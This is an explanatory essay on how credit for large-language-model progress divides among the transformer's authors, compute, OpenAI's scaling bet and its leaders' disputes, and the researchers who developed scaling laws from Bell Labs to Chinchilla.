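- Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first transformer models. Vaswani was also "crucially involved in every aspect of this work."
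- Noam Shazeer proposed the scaled attention formula, the multiple heads and the method of marking positions, and became the other person involved in nearly every detail.
- Niki Parmar designed, built, tuned and evaluated countless variants.
- Llion Jones tried further variants and was responsible for the first codebase, for running the trained models efficiently and for the visualisations.
- Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent "countless long days" on a replacement codebase, tensor2tensor, which greatly improved the results and sped up the research.

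This is good evidence of who proposed what, because all eight published it under their names in 2017, before the transformer was famous and before most of them had companies of their own to promote. It is weaker evidence of how much each contribution mattered. It describes wider roles for Vaswani and Shazeer than for the others, which is hard to reconcile with equal contribution unless "equal" means that the team agreed to share the credit equally.

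The experiments in "Attention Is All You Need" measured the effects of only some contributions to the project. Using one attention head instead of eight lowered the score by 0.9 BLEU, so Shazeer's proposal to use multiple heads had a measurable effect. Replacing his position method with a learned one made almost no difference. No experiment measured the effect of the better codebase, and none could have measured the effect of Uszkoreit's proposal, without which there would have been no project.

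The footnote covers only the eight authors, so it doesn't establish how much they drew on other people's work. Uszkoreit and three colleagues outside the eight had written a 2016 paper on attention without a recurrent network. The eight also thank Nal Kalchbrenner, first author of the paper on ByteNet, a rival model, for his comments.

Google Research's *Transformer*, the blog post that announced the model in August 2017, credited all eight authors, but later accounts have tended to pick out one. By 2024, an NVIDIA photo caption called Vaswani the "lead author", although his name came first only because the order was random. *AI Transformed*, an interview with Shazeer, introduces him as the developer of multi-headed self-attention, which combines his proposal with Uszkoreit's. Radical Ventures, an investor in Gomez's company Cohere, republished a *New Yorker* feature by Stephen Marche that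 opens with Gomez, then a college intern. Each choice has an innocent explanation, but together they show how quickly credit shifts from a group to individuals. The usual citation, "Vaswani et al.", also singles out one author, as the order of names may have done for Lewontin and Hubby.

### Sutskever's "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever, one of the earliest advocates of scale, made the best-known recent statement of the algorithm view. In Patel's November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. He said it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers."

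He explained the age of scaling partly by companies' preference for safe investments. Pre-training gave them a recipe in which more data and compute reliably produced a better model, which was much less risky than asking researchers to discover something new. As a result, companies all did the same thing, until there were more companies than ideas. He repeated his warning that text would run out, and doubted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

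Sutskever's main argument is about how models learn. They do very well on hard tests but fail in odd ways. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one and, when told about that, bring back the first. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and will probably have the better career.

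One possible answer is Amodei's point that evolution gives people a head start that models lack. Sutskever accepted this for sight and movement, but pointed out that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and those skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concluded that people may have a better learning method, in which case researchers could find it. He also mentioned that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would support the compute view.

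When Patel asked what the better method might be, Sutskever said he had opinions but couldn't discuss them freely. So nobody outside his company can check his strongest claim, that he has promising ideas about the missing method.

But Sutskever had a stake in the answer as a founder of Safe Superintelligence (SSI). The company had raised $3 billion by then, while Patel cited estimates that OpenAI alone was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. SSI could not outspend a rival of that size, and Sutskever described it as "squarely an 'age of research' company."

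He soon clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). This makes his claim much harder to test, because it is compatible with almost any amount of progress.

SSI's history fits the view that ideas come first and compute follows. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and access to new hardware that would increase the company's compute about tenfold. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) quoted Sutskever as saying that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". By then the company had raised more than $7 billion but had released no notable model or paper. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close. Until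 SSI shows a product, its funding reflects Sutskever's reputation and isn't evidence for his theory.

Patel has since become more optimistic about where new ideas will come from. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, November 2026) says that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away. If that is right, compute will start to produce algorithms, and dividing the credit between the two will be much harder.

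### Whether another design would have served

Someone who credits the progress mainly to compute can accept all this and still doubt that the transformer was necessary. Gwern thought that recurrent networks would probably have worked too, at a higher cost. Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, has said something similar. On NVIDIA's panel he compared recurrent networks to the steam engine and transformers to internal combustion. He said the industrial revolution could have run on steam alone, but "it would just have been a pain."

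How much slower progress would have been without the transformer depends on whether the older design's disadvantage stays the same as models grow. If an LSTM always needed five times the compute of a transformer to reach the same loss, and the compute used in training runs grew fivefold a year, relying on LSTMs would have delayed progress by about one year. A delay that short would do little to weaken the view that compute drove the progress.

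Now suppose instead that the transformer and the LSTM start with the same loss at the same compute, but the transformer's loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05 and the LSTM's only to C^−0.04, where C is compute as a multiple of the starting amount. The LSTM then needs C^1.25 to match the transformer's loss at C. When the transformer has 10,000 times the starting compute, the LSTM needs ten times as much as the transformer. At 100 million times, it needs a hundred times as much. These exponents are invented, but they show how a small difference in slope can eventually make matching the newer design with the older one too expensive for any budget.

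To settle the question, researchers would have to train LSTMs and transformers on the same data, at a wide range of sizes, and tune both with equal effort. The test would need long passages, because the two designs differ most in how well they connect distant words. Kaplan and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in 2020 and found that LSTMs kept up on early words in a passage but fell behind on later ones. Researchers should also measure chip time as well as FLOP, because an LSTM's main handicap is that it leaves chips idle.

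The transformer's long dominance is weaker evidence that it is the best design than it seems, because engineers have spent years adapting chips and software to it, and a rival has to be good enough to overcome that head start too. Its inventors think it can be improved on. "I think the world needs something better than the transformer," Gomez said on the panel. The amount of computation attention needs on long texts gives researchers a practical reason to look for alternatives. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, keeps a running state as an LSTM does, but updates it simply enough that chips can process a whole passage in parallel during training.

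If a design like Mamba replaced the transformer in the leading models, the transformer would prove to be one good answer among several, and its eight authors would deserve less credit. They already deserve less because several teams were trying to get rid of the sequential chain in 2016 and 2017. Kaiser, one of the eight, had worked on another of these attempts. If Merton was right about multiple discovery, somebody else would probably have found a network that trained in parallel and connected distant words well.

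But Mamba is also a new algorithm, so its success wouldn't show that more compute would have been enough without one. To show that, someone would have to train a design that predates the transformer, such as an LSTM or ConvS2S, to GPT-3's level at a price somebody would have paid.

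## The view that credit belongs to those who committed to large training runs

GPT-3 was ten times the size of the largest earlier dense language model, meaning one that uses every parameter for every token. Some people think OpenAI's willingness to pay for such a large training run deserves more credit than the chips or the algorithms. They argue that the transformer and the method of pre-training it were public, and that several companies owned far more computers than OpenAI, but that OpenAI was the first to organise itself around the belief that a much larger model would be much better.

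Gwern makes this case in *Is OpenAI OK?*, an essay prompted by Sutskever's departure from OpenAI. The company had far fewer resources than Google's laboratories or Facebook's, he writes, but its researchers "bet big on scaling laws & unsupervised learning" just as both began to work. He credits individuals, including Alec Radford, Sutskever, Kaplan and Amodei, and calls their advantage taste. Once they had shown that the approach worked, any company with enough money could follow.

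The ideas were public, but OpenAI may not have been alone in acting on them, because Google was also training very large models.

### Pre-training before GPT

In 2015, two Google researchers, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le, described the basic recipe in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*. They trained an LSTM on unlabelled text, then trained it further on labelled examples, a step researchers call fine-tuning. For the first step they tried two tasks, predicting the next word and reproducing a passage the LSTM had just read. They then tested whether the LSTM could tell favourable film reviews from hostile ones. An LSTM that started from random parameters got 13.5 percent wrong. One that had first learned to reproduce text got 7.2 percent wrong, and one that had first learned to predict the next word did almost as well.

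Dai and Le also found that more unlabelled text helped, even when it came from a different source. On short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, adding 7.9 million Amazon film reviews to pre-training cut the error rate from 20.3 to 16.7 percent. This was small-scale evidence for scaling up pre-training, five years before GPT-3.

Few people followed it up at first. The 2017 revision of *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) cited only two studies, Dai and Le's and one from OpenAI, as rare examples of the benefits of unsupervised pretraining.

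For the OpenAI study *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Training took about a month on four graphics cards. The researchers gave the network no labels showing which reviews were favourable, but one of its 4,096 units tracked this. A simple cut-off on this unit's value classified 92.3 percent of film reviews correctly, and using all the other units as well added only 0.6 percentage points. When the researchers fixed the unit at one extreme or the other, the network wrote favourable or hostile reviews.

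This "sentiment neuron" was good evidence that a network can learn something about meaning just by predicting text. Radford and colleagues also found a limit, which they called a capacity ceiling. On reviews of local businesses, a ten-thousandfold increase in labelled examples raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point. They suspected that one cause was that the training text was too narrow, since product reviews contain little about hospitality or location.

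Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder (2018), who worked outside the big laboratories, used broader text. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, they trained an LSTM on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words, before adapting it to each task. Careless fine-tuning can erase what a model has learned, so they changed the lower layers less than the upper ones and unlocked the layers one at a time from the top. Their method, ULMFiT, beat the best earlier results on six tests of text classification, making 18 to 24 percent fewer errors on most of them. Given 100 labelled film reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, it matched a model trained from scratch on a hundred times as many labels.

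Howard and Ruder credited Dai and Le with first proposing to fine-tune a language model. They argued that researchers had been held back by not knowing how to train such models well, rather than by the idea itself. By early 2018, anyone could download a working language model that had learned from general text and could adapt to many tasks, though it was small and not a transformer.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

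OpenAI put the transformer into this recipe in June 2018 and then enlarged the result twice.

| | GPT-1 | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | June 2018 | February 2019 | May 2020 |
| Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | a few thousand books, 5 GB | 8 million web pages, 40 GB | 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web |
| Compute in FLOP | 8.3 × 10¹⁹ | not published | 3.1 × 10²³ |
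| What was new | one transformer, fine-tuned for many tasks | tasks without fine-tuning | tasks learned from examples in the prompt |

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-1, *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018), described the approach as "a combination of two existing ideas: transformers and unsupervised pre-training." OpenAI added that the work built on Dai and Le and extended ULMFiT to a wider range of tasks. GPT-1 beat the previous best on 12 of the 15 scores OpenAI listed. On a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, for instance, the score rose from 77.6 to 86.5.

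Training GPT-1 took a month on a single machine with eight graphics chips. OpenAI listed this as a drawback because it was expensive by the standards of the field, though it was a small risk for a company. OpenAI also wrote in its announcement that the hardware was ordinary and the text small, so there was "significant room for improvement" from more compute and data. This public forecast appeared nine months before Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*.

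OpenAI had also noticed that GPT-1 could do some tasks without fine-tuning. The researchers added the word "very" to the end of a sentence from a film review and checked whether GPT-1 gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability as the next word. The model was right about 80 percent of the time.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) focused on whether a language model could do tasks without being trained specifically for them. They reasoned that the web contains many tasks with their answers, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation, and that a large enough model should learn to do these tasks because doing them helps it predict the text. They collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, and trained models of four sizes, the smallest of which was the same size as GPT-1.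 The largest model set records on seven of eight standard collections of text without having trained on them. In answering questions about a passage, it matched or beat three of four systems trained on over 127,000 examples.

GPT-2 was much worse at recalling facts. Brown and colleagues later noted that it answered only 4 percent of the questions in one test drawn from Google searches. But scores rose steadily with model size, and even the largest model could still have learned more from its training text. Radford and colleagues did not publish how much compute they used to train it. At about four characters per token, one pass through the 40 gigabytes of text would have taken roughly 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, slightly more than all of GPT-1's training, and training probably involved many passes.

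A user could put up to about a hundred worked examples of a task in GPT-3's prompt, and the model would continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues reported that it answered 64.3 percent of the questions in a trivia test correctly with no examples and 71.2 percent with them. The best earlier system, which was fine-tuned for the task and could look up information, scored 68.0 percent. On a test drawn from Google searches, GPT-3 scored 29.9 percent, compared with 44.5 percent for the earlier system.

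The most telling result was on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Other researchers had recently found that doubling a model's size gained just 1.5 percent on this test, and concluded that expanding hardware and data "by orders of magnitude is not the path forward." With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 raised the record from 68.0 to 86.4 percent. Researchers were still arguing against further scaling the year OpenAI did it, which supports the claim that the company took a real risk.

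Brown and colleagues discovered that a bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training text, but they could not afford to train the model again, so they kept it and estimated the bug's effect. GPT-3 had taken about 3,800 times as much compute as GPT-1, which came less than two years earlier.

### The emails on the cost of compute

Before OpenAI had a language model worth enlarging, it had decided that it needed far more compute. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails between its founders that show this. Some became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and OpenAI published others to rebut him. The parties therefore selected emails that suited them, but the emails are dated and the writers did not know they would be published.

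*Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, which OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, includes emails that show Sutskever changing his mind about the importance of compute. In February 2016 he told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked "key ideas", which come from top people, and that massive clusters of computers "play a less important role". By his update of 12 June 2017, he believed that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly."

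Sutskever's reason was that engineers could now combine hundreds of chips on one experiment. Until recently, a big cluster had let a company run more experiments at once but had not made any single experiment much bigger, so a university laboratory could keep up with Google. He thought this change had made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger. Musk answered the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to make sure compute was not a constraint.

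A month later Sutskever asked to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy them and $5 million to $6 million to run them for a year. He said spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year. Sutskever's July email supports this account, but the sum he requested for the coming year was under $20 million.

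Sutskever also estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI laboratories, had around 100,000 graphics chips, over 160 times as many as OpenAI. He was guessing about a rival while asking for money, but if he was even roughly right, Google could have trained a model like GPT-3 more easily than OpenAI could.

OpenAI wanted the chips for a program that played the video game Dota 2 and for a robotic hand, not for language models. Sutskever expected AGI to come from AI agents competing with one another in simulation, and he listed several key ideas that were still missing. He wrote that AI was no more a hardware game than "physics is a particle accelerator game", but that with fast enough computers researchers would find the right algorithms. This view is close to the weak version of the scaling hypothesis. Judging by the documents, OpenAI committed to compute in mid-2017 but to enlarging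 language models only after GPT-1.

Raising money for large training runs was the harder part. OpenAI said that Musk had given the nonprofit less than $45 million and that its other donors together had given more than $90 million (Fortune, 2024). Musk left the board in February 2018, and that December he wrote to his former colleagues: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm that could take investment, and Microsoft provided the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-3.

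If Gwern's estimate of about $5 million for GPT-3 is right, the final run cost a few percent of what OpenAI's nonprofit had raised. OpenAI staked less on that one run than people sometimes suggest. It made a larger commitment when it changed its legal structure to pay for many such runs, and Microsoft shared that commitment.

### Google's larger models

The best objection to OpenAI's claim is that Google researchers had announced a more ambitious goal first. In January 2017, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* that they aimed to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words, and that more hardware should make this possible. They had already trained models with up to 137 billion parameters on 100 billion words of news. The largest had over three-quarters as many parameters as GPT-3, which came more than three years later.

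The network had a mixture of experts between two LSTM layers. The mixture contained up to 131,072 small networks, called experts, each with about a million parameters. For every word, a separate gating network scored the experts and selected a handful, and only those ran. Shazeer and colleagues could therefore add parameters almost without adding compute. Without correction, the gating network kept selecting the same few experts, which then learned faster and were selected even more often, so the team added a penalty for uneven use.

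All the model sizes Google compared on the news text used about 8 million multiply-add pairs per word to make a prediction. Counting each pair as two operations and adding the backward pass gives 48 million FLOP per word, or about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the 100 billion words, excluding the final output layer. GPT-1 used about 17 times as much, and GPT-3 about 65,000 times as much. Google was far ahead in parameters, but it had not yet committed to a training run that used a large amount of compute.

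The results also gave less reason to keep scaling up than GPT-2's did. At 68 billion parameters, perplexity, another measure of prediction error, was 39 percent lower than for an ordinary LSTM with the same compute, but at 137 billion it rose again, perhaps because each word used too small a part of the network. Still, the paper shows that four of its authors, Shazeer, Le, Hinton and Jeff Dean, wanted enormous language models before Sutskever asked for his 5,000 chips and probably before Amodei wrote his memo.

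Google soon pulled ahead in compute as well. Brown and colleagues estimate that the largest version of BERT, a transformer that Google published in October 2018, took about six times as much compute as GPT-1. T5, from October 2019, had 11 billion parameters and took about 400 times as much as GPT-1. GPT-3 then used nearly ten times as much as T5.

Companies besides OpenAI also saw that bigger models were better. NVIDIA's *MegatronLM* cited BERT and GPT-2 as proof of the benefits of scale and addressed how to fit models with billions of parameters into the memory of many chips. NVIDIA reached 8 billion parameters in 2019, and Microsoft reached 17 billion in early 2020. With at least three other companies training models that large, someone would probably have reached GPT-3's size within a few years. OpenAI deserves credit for getting there sooner, in one tenfold step, and for showing that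 a single model could learn tasks from its prompt.

### The quarrel over the language project

Even if OpenAI deserves the credit for committing early, its leaders disagreed about which of them had earned it. The fullest account is by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin (2026), in a *Wall Street Journal* article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. They interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and people close to the leaders, but named almost none of these sources.

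By this account, the trouble started after Radford had laid the groundwork for the GPT models. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, wanted to join the work, but Dario Amodei, then research director, strongly opposed it. Amodei's sister Daniela, who was leading the language project with Radford, told Brockman that he couldn't take part, and when Sam Altman asked her to find a way, she offered to step down instead. Dario then listed reasons for keeping Brockman out at a staff meeting, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. Radford was mortified that his preferences were being used in a fight between executives. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

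Documents from the time support some of these people's claims much better than others.

Radford has the best record, and it rests on published papers rather than anyone's memory. He was first author of the sentiment neuron, GPT-1 and GPT-2 papers, and Brown and colleagues credit him with first demonstrating that language models can learn from a few examples.

Sutskever co-authored all of these papers, including the GPT-3 paper, which names him as an early advocate of scale. His emails independently confirm that he was arguing for more compute by June 2017. But they also show that he ranked compute below ideas in early 2016 and was still looking to games for the breakthrough in 2017, which limits his claim to credit.

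The record of Dario Amodei's role starts with the GPT-2 paper, which lists him and Sutskever last, where senior researchers usually appear, and marks their contributions as equal. GPT-3 provides stronger evidence, because according to its contribution statement he designed and led the research. He helped write that paper, but so did nine colleagues, and Radford and Sutskever are among its listed authors. He was not an author of the sentiment neuron or GPT-1 papers, so his claim to have foreseen the importance of scale before GPT-2 rests on his unpublished memo and his recollection of it.

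Only Hagey and Jin report that Daniela Amodei led the project with Radford. The GPT-3 paper does not list her as an author or mention her in its contribution statement or acknowledgments. Her absence isn't evidence that she didn't lead the project, because such lists record research and engineering and often leave out managers.

Brockman's documented role was in fundraising. In July 2017 he proposed to Musk that OpenAI become a for-profit company combining AI research and hardware from 2018. The GPT-3 paper only thanks him, with three others, for helping to run evaluations. This fits the *Journal*'s report that his colleagues kept him off the language project, and is one of the few points on which a public document supports the newspaper's unnamed sources.

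Altman's name does not appear anywhere in the GPT-3 paper. Emails from November 2015 show him planning the organisation with Musk, and he took over the leadership after Musk left. Any credit he has for GPT-3 is for providing an organisation that could pay for it. That is a serious claim if credit depends on commitment. The documents don't settle how much of that was his doing and how much was Brockman's, Sutskever's or Microsoft's.

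The dispute over credit has also drawn attention away from the people who did most of the work. Tom Brown, Ben Mann, Nick Ryder and Melanie Subbiah share first authorship of the GPT-3 paper, and Brown, Mann and Ryder helped to build the training system and ran the pre-training experiments. This resembles what Robert Merton called the Matthew effect, in which well-known scientists get more credit than lesser-known ones for similar work.

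Sutskever has testified under oath about OpenAI's leaders, but mostly about a later conflict. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, covers his part in Altman's brief removal as chief executive in November 2023. He confirmed writing to board members that Altman showed a consistent pattern of lying and "pitting his execs against one another", which resembles the *Journal*'s account of the earlier years. But Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from one colleague, Mira Murati, and had not checked several of her stories with the people concerned. An internal investigation later cleared Altman, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*.

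When asked whether relying on second-hand knowledge had been a mistake, Sutskever replied that it can be useful but is "an invitation for further investigation". The scenes that Hagey and Jin describe can also be useful but call for further investigation, because most of their sources work or worked for one of two companies, both preparing to go public.

### The departure to Anthropic

At the end of 2020, Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with nearly a dozen colleagues to found Anthropic. They have said they left over safety concerns. The Information attributes their departure to differences over how to run an AI company, given the speed and risks of the technology.

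There is evidence that Dario had these concerns while he was still at OpenAI. According to Hagey and Jin, Brockman suggested in 2017 that OpenAI could sell AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Dario thought this was close to treason, since the buyers would include Russia and China, and he considered resigning. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo contrasting companies that try to do good by selling products with companies that study the dangers of AI for the public benefit. He thought the right mixture was 25 percent of the first kind and 75 percent of the second. The memo has not been published in full, but if this description is accurate, he made the argument before Anthropic existed and needed a public image.

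The same article gives plenty of evidence of resentment over credit and power. Dario told people that Altman underplayed his role, and he was angry in 2018 to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. In November 2019 Altman wrote to the board that Dario would become a vice president, report directly to him and get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Dario had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". That email is the best evidence that credit was an issue, because it shows the two men had negotiated over publicity a year before the split.

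The truce failed within months. Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, and they shouted at him when he denied having named his source. In March 2020 the executives reviewed one another's work, and Brockman accused Daniela of creating bureaucracy to get her way. When Altman later went to Dario's house to ask him to stay, Dario said he would report only to the board and could not work with Brockman.

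These terms were about authority, but they don't show that safety was a pretext. Whoever ran the language project had a large say in how fast OpenAI built bigger models and what it did with them. Someone could want that position out of fear of the technology or a desire for recognition, and Dario may well have had both motives.

The split also makes it harder to credit an organisation with the commitment to scale. Besides Dario Amodei, Anthropic's founders included Brown, Mann, Kaplan and McCandlish, who between them had predicted GPT-3's gains, built much of its training system and run its experiments. OpenAI kept the model, the cluster and the partnership with Microsoft. The two companies nearly merged in November 2023, in the days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Sutskever testified that Anthropic was at first excited about the merger, and The Information reported that it might have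 put Amodei in charge of OpenAI.

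## Who first showed that results improve predictably with scale

In 1993, researchers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, fitted a curve to neural networks similar to the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020. Baidu did the same for language models in 2017. Many people treat the 2020 paper as the discovery of scaling laws, and its measurements supported OpenAI's decision to train GPT-3.

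All these curves are built from power laws. In a power law, the error falls by the same fraction each time some input grows by the same factor. If the error is proportional to D^−0.5, where D is the number of training examples, quadrupling the examples halves the error, and quadrupling them again halves it again. If the exponent is −0.1 instead, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many examples.

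| Study | What the researchers varied | Range | Fitted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs, 1993 | examples | parts of a set of 60,000 digits | a + b/D^α |
| Microsoft, 2001 | text | up to a billion words | none |
| Baidu, 2017 | data, with the best model size for each amount | 100- to 1,000-fold | a/D^α |
| MIT and others, 2019 | data and parameters | up to 64-fold in data, 16,000-fold in parameters | a/D^α + b/N^β + c |
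| OpenAI, 2020 | parameters, data and compute | 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, 22 million to 23 billion tokens | a separate power law for each, and a joint one |
| DeepMind, 2022 | parameters and data | 70 million to 16 billion parameters, 5 billion to 500 billion tokens | E + A/N^α + B/D^β |

N is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants that the researchers chose to fit their results.

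### Learning curves before large language models

In 1992, before most of the measurements were made, Shun-ichi Amari and colleagues derived that error should fall as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent of 0.5, 1 or 2 depending on the assumptions. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), the Baidu study, cites this work.

At Bell Labs, Corinna Cortes and four colleagues measured the curve so they could choose between network designs without training each one on all their data. The networks were meant to read handwritten digits, and training one on all 60,000 examples could take three weeks. The usual shortcut was to compare designs on a small part of the data and train only the best one on the rest, but the best design on a small sample may not be the best on a large one. Cortes and her colleagues instead trained each design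 on several small samples, fitted a curve to its errors, and used the curve to estimate the error on the full set. In their formula, a is the error that would remain however many examples the network had. A design with more errors on small samples could still be the better choice if its a was lower.

Cortes and colleagues were already using a scaling law for its main practical purpose, predicting the result of an expensive training run from cheap ones. However, they varied only the amount of data and used only small networks. Neither Baidu's researchers nor OpenAI's mention the Bell Labs paper in their surveys of earlier work, which is the kind of neglect that Merton described.

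In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill, at Microsoft, asked the same question about language. Their programs had to choose between words that people confuse, such as "principle" and "principal". Banko and Brill trained several simple learning methods on up to a billion words, far more than was usual, and accuracy was still rising at a billion. They suggested that researchers might do better to spend less on new algorithms and more on collecting text. They did not fit a law to their results, though Hestness and colleagues later judged that the programs' error rates appear to follow one.

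### What Baidu measured

Hestness and colleagues tested whether the pattern held for modern deep networks in general. They trained leading networks for four kinds of task on samples of the data, starting with a tiny fraction and roughly doubling it each time. At each step they searched for the network size that gave the lowest error. In every task, error fell as a power law as the amount of data grew. The project used about 50 years of graphics-chip time.

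| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 36,000 times |

The last column follows from the exponents. All of them are well below the 0.5 or 1 that most theories predicted, and nobody could explain why. On these figures, predicting words looked like one of the tasks where buying more data would help least. Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need significantly more data to become significantly more accurate.

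Baidu's researchers also found that a better design lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. Two quite different recurrent networks, an LSTM and a recurrent highway network, had almost the same exponent on word prediction. If that were true of every design, a new algorithm would only reduce the data needed by a fixed proportion, which would support the view that compute drove the progress. But Baidu did not test transformers, the most important change of design, and the LSTM's weakness on later words in a passage suggests that the result may not extend to them.

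Baidu's researchers came close to a law for compute but did not fit one. They wrote that their curves could be used to project the compute needed for a given accuracy, and that each faster generation of chips should bring a predictable gain. Their largest experiments had run out of memory or taken as long as six weeks.

A rough compute law follows from their numbers. The best size for a word-level language model grew as D^0.69, where D is the amount of training data. If training goes through the data a fixed number of times, compute (C) grows with parameters times data, or D^1.69. Loss fell as D^−0.066, so it falls as C^−0.039. OpenAI's later figure was C^−0.050.

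### One formula for data and model size

Hestness and colleagues had to search for the right model at every size of data set, which is expensive. In September 2019, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied data and model size independently and fitted one formula to all the results:

error = a/D^α + b/N^β + c

One term shrinks as the data grows and another as the model grows, while c never goes away. If a developer enlarges only the model, the error levels off at a height set by the data, and the reverse is also true. (They added a correction for models so small, or so poorly supplied with data, that they can only guess.)

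Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the formula to small training runs and used it to predict the results of larger ones. The small runs used at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, yet the predictions had an average error under 5 percent on both photographs and Wikipedia text. Their largest language model had 41 million parameters, a small fraction of GPT-2's size.

### OpenAI's law for compute

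Kaplan and colleagues carried the method to transformers and to a much wider range. They fitted a separate law for each input, to be used when the other inputs are plentiful:

- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 for parameters
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 for tokens of data
- L = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050 for compute in FLOP

Only the compute law was new. It assumes that the developer chooses the best model size for each amount of compute, and it held as compute increased by a factor of a hundred million.

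Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 and its developer trains a new one with ten times the compute. The new loss is 3.0 × 10^−0.050, or 2.67, which is 11 percent lower. Another factor of ten brings it to 2.38. Halving the original loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

Those returns are poor but steady, so a company could estimate a model's loss before paying to train it. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in ability, and thought someone should check whether lower loss kept improving results on useful tasks.

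They also fitted a joint law for parameters and data:

L = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

The loss must eventually level off, but none of these formulas does. Kaplan and colleagues calculated where their laws would contradict one another. Their recommended method of allocating compute added data so slowly that, at around 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. They gave this figure an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction and described the point as many orders of magnitude away. Four months later, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had used more than a third of the compute they had estimated for that point.

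### How to divide a larger budget

The contradiction came from the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that, for a compute budget C, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and the number of training tokens should both grow as about C^0.5, where C is training compute. The paper is usually known as Chinchilla, after the model its DeepMind team trained to test the rule.

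A model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens is close to DeepMind's recommendation for that compute budget. With a hundred times the compute, OpenAI's rule would make the model 29 times as large (100^0.73) and the dataset 3.5 times as large (100^0.27), while DeepMind's would make both ten times as large.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 |
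| 100 times the compute, OpenAI's rule | 29 billion | 69 billion | 2.4 |
| 100 times the compute, DeepMind's rule | 10 billion | 200 billion | 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and estimated in three ways how to split compute between model size and training data. First, they trained models of each size for four lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each to find the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted a formula for loss to all the results. In these three estimates, the best number of parameters grew in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, respectively.

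For the main test, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute it had used for Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

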